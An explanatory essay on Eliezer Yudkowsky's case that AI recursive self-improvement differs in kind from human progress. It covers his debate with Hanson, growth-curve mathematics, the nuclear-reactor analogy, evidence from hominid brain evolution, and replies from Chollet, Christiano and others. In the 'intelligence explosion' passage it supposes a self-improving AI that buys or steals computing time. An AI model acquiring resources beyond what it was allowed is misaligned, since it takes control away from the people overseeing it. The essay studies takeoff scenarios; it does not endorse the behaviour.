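# Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI self-improvement differs in kind from the progress of civilization

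## What difference does Yudkowsky see between AI self-improvement and human progress?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system uses its gains in ability to produce further gains, in itself or in its successors. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good's machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

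Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has defended a version of that thesis since the 1990s. He expects an AI to eventually improve so fast that people will have little or no time to react. He and his critic Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, call this "FOOM", or a hard takeoff.

An obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that people have always used tools to make better tools. Farming fed specialists who then improved farming, and engineers design each new computer chip on machines that contain the previous one. If that counts as self-improvement, civilization has been improving itself for ten thousand years, and an AI that helps to build a better AI continues the same process.

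Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the human brain stayed fixed throughout this progress. Gains from farming, science and computing built on each other, but nobody could use them to produce a larger brain, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. Chip designers work with much the same 1,250 cubic centimeters of brain as the first farmers did. An AI could use its gains to improve all three, so he expects its growth curve to rise well above the human one. He uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra thinking ability comes from using the output of thinking to create better, larger or faster minds. In his ranking, adding more minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most.

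### Five levels of improvement

Yudkowsky had worked out the distinction in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted the exchange, with their comments, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In his post of December 1, titled "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky sorts everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels:

- The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For humans that is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers and, past some point, the AI itself.
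- The cognitive level is the work of the neural circuitry, or of an AI's basic algorithms.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge of how to find things out, such as mathematics and the scientific method.
- Knowledge is what people find out with it, for instance how gravity works.
- The object level is the particular job, such as a bridge.

A capable AI asked to write a chess program would work much as a human programmer does, applying what it knows through algorithms that it did not choose. But if it is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it may itself run on the algorithm it is trying to improve. If it finds an improvement, it can install it in itself and approach the next problem with a different mind. The object level (the problem being solved) and the metacognitive level (the algorithms that solve it) are then the same.

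Yudkowsky argues that nothing like AI self-improvement has happened to people. Natural selection built the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the cognitive level has stayed roughly the same for the last ten thousand. Some populations may have evolved small differences in temperament, but he counts these as adjustments to a few settings, far smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. All the visible progress in that period took place on the lower levels. He thinks people underrate the cognitive level because they cannot observe it in themselves. A person can trace a success back to something she knew but has no idea how her hippocampus stored that knowledge.

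In the same post, Yudkowsky grants that human knowledge helps produce more knowledge at a self-sustaining rate, and that science and professional specialization raised that rate. He and Hanson disagree over whether a feedback loop that runs through fixed brains is a guide to one that runs through changing brains. Hanson replied that almost any new thing looks unprecedented under one description and familiar under another, so the issue is which description is more useful. He added that growth had opened up new channels for growth before. Yudkowsky answered that a description too coarse to mention the new loop cannot justify extending the old trends past it. That seems right, but it shows only that the two cases are built differently, not how much the difference affects a growth curve. Yudkowsky turned to mathematics to address that question.

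### Folding a growth curve in on itself

If the owner of a bond that pays $10 a year spends the interest, the total collected grows in a straight line, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. An owner who uses the interest from the same bond to buy more bonds gets compound growth, because the output, the interest, becomes new input.

In general, suppose that some outside effort pushes a quantity y along a curve as time t passes, so that y = F(t). Yudkowsky's "recursion" replaces this with

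dy/dt = F(y),

where the level already reached sets the speed of further progress. A straight line, y = mt, turns into dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential.

A single reinvestment does not create a feedback loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of December 5, 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a friend earning $100,000 a year who buys one $10,000 bond, collects $500 a year from it and believes he has harnessed compound interest, though his income has risen only once, by half a percent. To test for a loop, Yudkowsky proposes giving the friend a $10,000 windfall. If his rate of earning rises afterwards, and keeps rising with every further windfall, there is a loop.

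He then applied the test to Intel, whose engineers already used computers to design computers. He guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the past or future might change the doubling time of Moore's law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen. A former Intel employee who had worked in process engineering disagreed in a comment on the post. The commenter said that chip design depends on heavy physical simulation, and thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. By the commenter's estimate, computers from ten years ahead might make design cycles hundreds of times faster, though they would speed up the physical experiments behind new manufacturing methods much less. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea the work relied so much on simulation. The loop in his favorite example of a weak one was therefore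 probably a good deal stronger than he supposed, and the line between using computers and being improved by them is less clear than the post suggests.

His contrasting case puts the engineers themselves on the chips, as software copies of human minds. Moore's law then runs on their time instead of the calendar's. Yudkowsky gives the sum in the 2013 paper. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and

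18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months,

at which point computing speed is infinite. The calculation is older than his use of it: *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, traces it to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Yudkowsky calls it naive and does not think the mechanism important in practice. Physical limits would stop it, and it covers only faster minds, while he expects most of the gain to come from better-designed ones. He uses it because a faster mind is easier to picture than a smarter one.

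What the folding does depends entirely on the shape of F. Leaving out constants, with C standing for a date that the starting point fixes, the main cases are these:

| Shape of F | Pushed from outside, y = F(t) | Folded in, dy/dt = F(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | log t | about t log t, barely faster than a straight line |
| Straight line | t | e^t, exponential |
| Square | t² | 1/(C − t), infinite at time C |
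| Exponential | e^t | −ln(C − t), infinite at time C |

The top row shows the skeptic's case. In a 2018 article for CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, the computer scientist Edward Felten used computer chess as his example. Computing power and algorithms improved exponentially for more than thirty years, but chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose along a nearly straight line. If designing better machines is similar, machine intelligence would grow like t log t, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Felten found this plausible, and thought it enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

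The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because the Elo scale is logarithmic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a straight line in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no known natural unit, so F cannot be read off a chart. Changing the scale can turn a line into an exponential and back, but it cannot turn either into a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date, so only the lower half of the table does not depend on the choice of units.

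Hanson also objected to the equation. To him, Yudkowsky seemed to use "recursion" to mean either growth that accelerates or a loop in which each factor encourages the next. Many loops of the second kind never accelerate. If the word meant the change from F(t) to F(y), Hanson argued, it was an open question which AIs would obey such an equation, and the model left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, and that it can be detected by intervening and seeing whether progress changes "tremendously" or only a little. Hanson asked where the line between the two lay, but Yudkowsky did not give a number.

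Yudkowsky had already conceded in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that most AIs would not take off, and that a process feeding back into itself can stall for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. His standard example is the optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Run on its own code, it speeds itself up once and then cannot improve further. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules of thumb and even its rules for revising them, made some progress and then stalled.

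Yudkowsky added that with sublinear returns, a process folded in on itself would be slower than the original. His logarithmic example contradicts this, since t log t soon exceeds log t.

Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", and that steady progress at a human pace would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. This does not follow from the mathematics alone. If F is y raised to any power between zero and one, a wide range, growth is smooth and falls between linear and exponential, without stalling or exploding. His conclusion also needs a premise about which F is correct, which he draws from history, especially the evolution of hominid brains, where he sees no sign of diminishing returns.

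### The reactor and the factor k

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor as a simpler example of a process whose output becomes its input. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor from uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When applied to minds, k is the reinvestment factor, or how much further improvement each unit of improvement brings about.

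Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and neutron-absorbing rods kept it below that point while the team added the last layer. On December 2, 1942, the team withdrew one rod in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose and leveled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down.

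The pile's k was 1.0006. Yudkowsky explains that the pile stayed manageable because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which a splitting atom gives off at once, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain a reaction. The reaction needed the late neutrons to grow, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

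At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 rounds of the reaction, however long each round lasts. In Fermi's pile the average round lasted about a tenth of a second, so the reaction doubled in about two minutes. With prompt neutrons alone, a round would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The reaction would then have doubled twelve hundred times faster at the same k, solely because each round was shorter.

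Yudkowsky uses k to lay out three futures. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Computing problems tend to require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so an AI that spends work w on itself gains log(w), then log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is 1,000, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so improvement effectively stops after one round. (The logarithm limits growth more here than in Felten's version because it caps the level the AI reaches, while in Felten's it governs the speed of growth.) Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one, and life would go on mostly as before.

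If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows this way, exponentially, as smart agents reinvest what they produce, and supporters of this view see no reason why AI would be different. They expect no single AI to matter much beside billions of people. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year, and people would have some chance to respond. Yudkowsky attributes this position roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed it as a fair account.

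Yudkowsky's own position is the "intelligence explosion", in which k is far above 1 and self-improvement is "prompt" in the reactor sense. The first AI to achieve lasting returns on reinvestment rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, so it need not wait for anyone to build a chip factory. He would not say whether the climb to superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

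### What is reinvested, and how fast

The phrase "different in kind" therefore covers two claims. The first is that AI can reinvest its gains in the mind that does the improving, which is new. The second is that each round of improvement takes much less time than in any similar loop in human history. Either claim can be true without the other. If people learned to engineer more intelligent children, who grew up to engineer still more intelligent ones, the gains would go into brains, as the first claim requires, but each round would take about twenty years. A compiler run on its own code finishes a round in minutes but does not keep improving.

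For the most extreme outcomes, how long each round of improvement takes matters more than how large the improvement is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if rounds take a fixed time, or can't be shorter than some minimum, growth never reaches infinity by a finite date, however large the steps become, though it can still be faster than exponential. The rounds add up to 36 months only because each takes half as long as the one before. If building a new generation of chips could never take less than three months, the same researchers would settle into a doubling every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at six times the old pace.

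Yudkowsky gives an economic reason for expecting short rounds of self-improvement. He observes that an investment that multiplies a stake by 100 in a year is far worse than one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour, provided the owner can keep reinvesting. Over a year, the hourly investment would grow more than six-thousandfold. So an AI free to choose would improve its own code first and leave chip factories for later. He accepts that improvements to code must hit a ceiling eventually, but his forecast depends on that ceiling being well above human ability.

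## What does human evolution show about the returns on better minds?

The evolution of the human brain is the only known case in which minds improved enough to build a civilization, and the 2013 paper relies on it more than on any other evidence. Natural selection made those improvements, not the minds themselves, so the record gives a sample of the curve F without the feedback that arises when minds improve themselves. Yudkowsky has two main arguments that the curve did not flatten as hominids (the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage, which many biologists now call hominins) grew smarter.

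### Why brains grew when they could have shrunk

His first argument is about how a body divides its metabolic energy among the brain, the immune system and other uses. If an extra unit of energy produced more descendants when used for immunity than for the brain, selection would favor individuals who moved energy from the brain to immunity. The shift would stop when both uses gave about the same marginal fitness return, meaning the extra reproductive success from one more unit of energy.

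The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. An animal that already outwits every deer would then evolve a smaller brain, just as a household that already has all the light it wants uses less electricity after buying efficient bulbs. The brain would also shrink if one part of it were very hard to scale up. Yudkowsky compares this to making hot dogs. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first sausage takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine hot dogs take 9 + 45 = 54 units. Even if buns took no work, 54 units would not produce a tenth hot dog, because ten sausages take 55.

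Hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. (The review *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* gives 1,350 cubic centimeters for humans and 385 for chimpanzees, a ratio of three and a half.) Yudkowsky concludes that better neural "software" raised the return on having more brain. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

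A little algebra shows how much this rules out. Suppose the brain spends energy E, each unit of energy buys a units of thinking, and thinking is worth B(aE) in offspring. If a unit of energy is worth p elsewhere in the body, selection settles where

a × B′(aE) = p.

If B is a logarithm, making the brain more efficient doesn't change its size. If B is a square root, which also has diminishing returns, doubling the efficiency doubles the brain's energy use. The brain shrinks only where B flattens faster than a logarithm. So the growth of hominid brains is evidence against very sharply diminishing returns but is compatible with milder ones.

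Brains could also have grown without any change in software. If energy became easier to obtain (a lower p) or thinking became more useful (a higher B), the brain would expand even with logarithmic returns. Vergano (2014), in *Humans Evolved Weak Muscles to Feed Brain's Growth, Study Suggests*, reported on a metabolic study suggesting that human muscles weakened even faster than brains grew. That fits Yudkowsky's account, in which energy moved to a use with better returns, but it is also consistent with strong muscles having become less useful.

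Yudkowsky has a separate reason to credit the brain's software. If scaling up the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly. Fossils support his claim about speed. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists measure in living species. If the standard deviation was a tenth of the average brain size, roughly as it is today, steps of that size in a single direction would have quadrupled the brain's size in about a hundred generations. Something other than the difficulty of growing a larger organ must have slowed the brain's growth.

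Yudkowsky says the argument is qualitative and gives no figure for how much ability a larger brain adds. Difficult childbirth may have limited head size, in which case the fourfold increase is little evidence of what a still larger brain could do. But he doubts that head size is at that limit, since many people with large heads are born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that recent evolution has not selected strongly for larger brains as such. He is most confident that greater intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware. A fourfold increase was enough, and von Neumann does not seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size.

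More recent history looks less favorable to Yudkowsky's argument. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, reports that the average *Homo sapiens* brain peaked at 1,499 milliliters in the late Paleolithic and has shrunk since. By the logic of the 19 percent example, a brain that shrinks as it becomes more efficient has reached sharply diminishing returns, either on thinking or on brain tissue. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, adding that a smaller brain need not be less intelligent. People may also have come to rely on what others knew, which would have left each brain with less to do.

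### Did later improvements cost more?

His second argument is that evolution should have slowed down drastically if each gain in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last. By the dates he uses, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. Those dates cover only three points, and nobody knows how much intelligence each interval added. Yudkowsky responds that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace.

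Most studies since 2013 have found no steady slowdown in brain growth. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analyzed 285 fossil skulls and ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, body sizes and family trees. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found acceleration, though their best model was only slightly better than some of the alternatives.

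Other researchers find that brains grew less steadily. Gingerich finds growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, then almost none for 800,000 years, then growth again until about 10,000 years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (2013) links the largest jump, an 80 percent increase around the time *Homo erectus* appeared, to a period when lakes repeatedly filled and dried up in East Africa. If the climate set the pace, the timing of brain growth is weaker evidence of how hard each improvement was.

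Yudkowsky also points out that humans have no close rivals in intelligence. If the returns on better minds diminished strongly, the leading species should slow down and others should nearly catch up. This is the pattern with poison, where many species are poisonous and none dominates the "poison niche". If so, chimpanzees should have had time to develop at least a simple protolanguage while hominids were slowly working out complex grammar.

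This is persuasive about chimpanzees but less so about closer relatives. Tattersall reports that brains expanded independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. Until about 40,000 years ago, modern humans shared the world with Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as their own. Humans may therefore stand alone today partly because their nearest competitors died out. Larger brains were not an advantage everywhere, either. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimeters and was alive less than 100,000 years ago.

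### What the mutation formulas limit

A harder problem is that selection on brains probably intensified. As hominids came to rely more on intelligence, a better brain would have made more difference to survival. If selection became a thousand times stronger, progress could have stayed steady over time even as each unit of selection achieved far less.

Yudkowsky thinks intensified selection is very likely, but uses population genetics to limit how far returns could have fallen. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s, so that they have on average 1 + s times as many offspring as others. The chance that it spreads through the whole population is about 2s, and if it does, that takes about

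2 ln(N) / s generations,

where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 percent and the time is 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 22,000 years.

If the advantage were ten times smaller, a mutation's chance of spreading would fall to 0.6 percent and the time it took would rise to nearly 220,000 years. Fewer mutations would succeed and each would help less, so with the same supply of new mutations, the rate of improvement would fall a hundredfold. At an advantage of 0.03 percent, a single mutation would need more than two million years to spread, longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared, so hominids would hardly have evolved. Yudkowsky concludes that returns per mutation cannot have dropped very far.

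But s depends on both how much a mutation improves thinking and how many extra offspring that improvement brings, and the formulas limit only the product of the two. If mutations came to add a tenth as much ability while each bit of ability brought ten times as many extra offspring, s would not change. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and gives runaway sexual selection as an example. If everyone wants the smartest available mate, being only slightly smarter brings a large reproductive advantage. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such advantage, so he would discount the evidence to the extent that such selection happened.

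Sexual selection is a serious possibility. Tsompanidis, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *The Placental Steroid Hypothesis of Human Brain Evolution*, say researchers have long explained the human brain that way, though they themselves emphasize adaptations in female physiology. Culture creates a wider version of the same gap. Once there are valuable skills to copy, being a slightly better learner can bring far more benefit than it would have earlier. Püschel and colleagues say the accelerating pattern they report fits a feedback loop between brain size and culture, technology, language or social life. Such a loop would make each improvement in the brain more valuable without making the next one easier to find.

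*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) also supports this, using a model of women who use skills to obtain energy and divide it among their brains, ovarian follicles and the rest of their bodies. Starting from *Australopithecus*-sized brains and bodies, the model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominid species. Human-sized brains evolved when individuals mostly faced the environment alone and the returns on learning diminished weakly. Brains stayed smaller when those returns diminished strongly.

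Surprisingly, brains grew in the model without direct selection for brain size. They grew because selection favored fertility, and brain development was genetically correlated with fertility later in life. That contradicts an earlier study, which concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the expansion. The result weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, since brains in the model still support the skills that bring in energy, and his argument only requires that investment in brains yield returns in some way. The finding about learning matters more. It is consistent with his claim that returns did not fall sharply, but González-Forero suggests that they may have held up because skilled people could keep learning from knowledge that others had accumulated. The model does not simulate culture, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

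### From natural selection to engineers

Even a perfect record of brain evolution would only show what natural selection did, and engineers build AI. Yudkowsky applies the record to AI by arguing that evolution is a worse designer than engineers are. Evolution cannot plan ahead. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because it can rarely get there by steps that are each useful, whereas engineers can imagine the finished wheel. He compares evolution to a car industry in which each 2 percent improvement to an engine had a 4 percent chance of adoption and took a thousand generations to spread. He therefore expects any given improvement to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

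If engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took much less time to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than to reach *Homo erectus*, and humans share most of their brain architecture even with chimpanzees. He calls human intelligence the icing on the cake of chimpanzee intelligence.

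This step is weaker than the ones before it. Engineers could find every stage easier than evolution did and still find the later stages much harder than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky admits that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, because nothing we have observed suggests it. His own example of the wheel, though, shows how much what is hard for evolution can differ from what is hard for engineers.

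Fitness is also a poor measure of engineering success. Natural selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, and exceptional intelligence doesn't always do that. John von Neumann, for example, had one child. The constraints differ too. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and be fed through a long childhood, while AI developers have to pay for chips and find data. The fossil record is good evidence that fairly small changes to a brain can produce large gains in ability, but much weaker evidence about how quickly an engineer, or an AI, would find the next such change.

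Engineers may not follow the same route as evolution. Yudkowsky wrote that if the eighty-and-ninety-year story came true, he would conclude that someone had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like it. The language model GPT-3 comes close to this description. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that it was better than a chimpanzee at a wide range of text problems but less "deeply general."

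Intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and a selection effect could hide this, because nobody is around to notice on planets where it failed to evolve. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so nobody could tell from their times which locks were harder. But by the same reasoning, the very hard steps in evolution should be spread roughly evenly across Earth's history. One is unlikely to fall within the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, so he makes little adjustment for this effect.

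### Was the human jump a one-time gain?

The strongest objection is that better brains explain only a small part of what humans have achieved. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no individual brain did that. Language and cumulative culture let each generation add to the knowledge it inherits, so a population comes to know more than any member could discover alone. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. If most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from that change, we should not expect an equally large gap between humans and an AI with a better brain.

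Joseph Henrich and other researchers of cultural evolution have argued in detail for the importance of culture. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that gradually accumulated local technologies played a crucial part in humanity's rapid spread across the globe. They add that until recently, human artifacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. People had large brains for a very long time before they made much more complex artifacts.

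Yudkowsky first replies to the objection that culture needs the right kind of brain. He thinks chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He then suggests that humans may be only 1 percent of the way over the threshold for accumulating knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs could copy whole skills, or whole minds, exactly. His imaginary critic answers that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did.

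Yudkowsky finds it less plausible that humans have passed a final threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything. Some people cannot learn linear algebra, and nobody can rewrite their own brain to suit a new problem. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed real thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past. His skepticism is reasonable. The fossil record can show that one such threshold existed, but anyone arguing for others has to rely on what machines can do that brains cannot.

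Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for success as chimpanzees, not for skill at science or engineering, and that passing on knowledge brings little benefit to the individual who does it. A simple change that made apes much better at culture could therefore go unused for millions of years and then have a sudden effect. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, so they should pick up such improvements as they go, which would make progress smoother.

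Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, quotes the essay at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* but is only partly convinced. He argues that culture may become valuable abruptly, regardless of what is being selected for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill survives about ten rounds of copying on average, and at 95 percent it survives about twenty. He adds that developers can also miss simple ideas, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for years. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. In the comments, Rohin Shah defended Christiano, saying the point was that evolution was not selecting for culture or intelligence, while AI developers are, and not that evolution is stupid.

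Yudkowsky answered in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that natural selection works by adding genes and did not add very many between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans became capable in a huge number of fields that no ancestor faced. He concluded that, whatever evolution was selecting for, there are places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He accused Christiano of acknowledging that the circumstances differed and then going back to smooth progress as the default. Yudkowsky seems right that such places exist, but Christiano's point still weakens the inference about speed, because people who are looking for those places may find them in smaller steps.

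Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, tried to explain the whole human jump. Pope's 2023 essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* starts from the fact that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. In Pope's view, individual brains improved smoothly, and rapid progress began when culture started to preserve some of what they learned. Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into learning.

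A reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, places this account between "speculative" and "wrong". Passing on learned knowledge by means other than genes is so useful that many species do it in some form. If so, something else must explain why it took off only in humans, and better brains are an obvious candidate.

Pope's essay argues against the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalize during training, and it challenges only part of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. Yudkowsky's fossil evidence also suggests that individual brains improved smoothly. But if Pope is right, the spectacular payoff came mostly from culture rather than from better brains. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AIs start contributing to AI research, and says that human evolution offers no precedent for it because people have never been able to change their own brain architecture.

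## Does civilization already improve itself in the same way?

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the neural network library Keras, published an essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He agreed that gains in ability lead to further gains, but thought civilization had been improving itself this way for thousands of years. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, science and other people. He concluded that civilization as a whole would build superhuman AI, and that one such AI would be no more able than one person to build something greater than itself. The AI would join the existing loop of improvement, and he did not expect "better brains" to change that loop qualitatively.

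Chollet also thought the loop ran slowly. He argued that once part of a system starts to improve itself, other parts become bottlenecks that limit progress however much the rest improves. He concluded that such systems usually grow linearly or level off.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his institute, MIRI. He said he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, found some valuable critiques in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

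### Can one mind be smarter in general?

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

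(M + 1) / (M + N + 2),

so 150 heads and 75 tails lead to 151/227, or about two-thirds. Given enough tosses, it does well with any bias. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads and tails alternate will predict the next toss, while Laplace's rule stays near 50 percent. I think this settles the point about the theorem: it averages over worlds without any patterns, and nobody has to solve problems in those.

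Chollet also argued from experience that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world, and that a gifted child raised in the jungle would achieve little. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. In his view, human brains vary so little that we can learn almost nothing from their range about what other minds could do, just as the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans would fail too.

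The jungle example is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that a good brain is of little use without inherited knowledge. But an AI could get that knowledge by reading the internet, and the example doesn't show whether the AI could then add to it faster than civilization does.

### Is progress linear?

Chollet claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky correctly cited world GDP as a counterexample, since it has doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era. But GDP grows partly because there are more people and machines, so it is a poor measure of scientific progress, where Chollet's claim is more plausible.

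In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) argued that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He attributed this to discoveries becoming exponentially harder to make. To illustrate, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random value and difficulty. Researchers took turns making the most valuable set of discoveries their effort allowed. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

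Chollet saw an exponential decline in these results, but they fall by 61 percent and then 21 percent, whereas an exponential decline would have the same percentage drop each time. He also chose the random distributions because he had no data, though he later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied some data.

His model of a self-improving AI works similarly. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is worth less than the one before. If the first is worth 100 and each later one is worth half as much as the last, the total can never exceed 200. The AI's speed depends on its accumulated knowledge, so it levels off while each new discovery adds less, and progress falls toward zero. The stagnation comes from assuming that all future discoveries have a finite total value. Chollet granted that progress might be exponential for a while if enough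 big discoveries remained. Yudkowsky's forecast requires only that this phase last until AI is far beyond human ability, and the model doesn't determine whether it would.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and would not expect a single AI to have the same problem. In the 2013 paper, he also considered that problems may get harder about as fast as fields add scientists, or that each discovery may depend on earlier ones, leaving extra scientists little to do until those arrive. He admitted that in either case an AI spreading onto more hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do. He preferred less flattering explanations, such as Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die, but added that the sociology of science was not really his field.

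This concession matters more than Yudkowsky allows. If discoveries must come in sequence, a faster thinker could still get through the sequence sooner. If they become harder to make, an AI would face the same rising difficulty, and better institutions would not remove it. He offers only impressions as evidence that institutions are the main cause.

Boaz Barak also thinks civilization is already improving itself, but he rejects linear progress. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), he agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects this to continue mainly through better tools and better understanding, without anyone simulating a population of geniuses.

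### How fast could the loop run?

Chollet's examples of self-improving systems include robots that make better robots, empires that conquer the means to conquer more, and investments. Yudkowsky accepts these examples if "self-improving" means having any positive feedback loop. A nuclear bomb also fits that definition, and it matters a great deal that its loop runs faster than people can react. He calls Chollet's mistake "precedented, therefore harmless". Hydrogen bombs and supernovas both fuse atoms, but society's success in controlling the bombs does not show that it could control a supernova.

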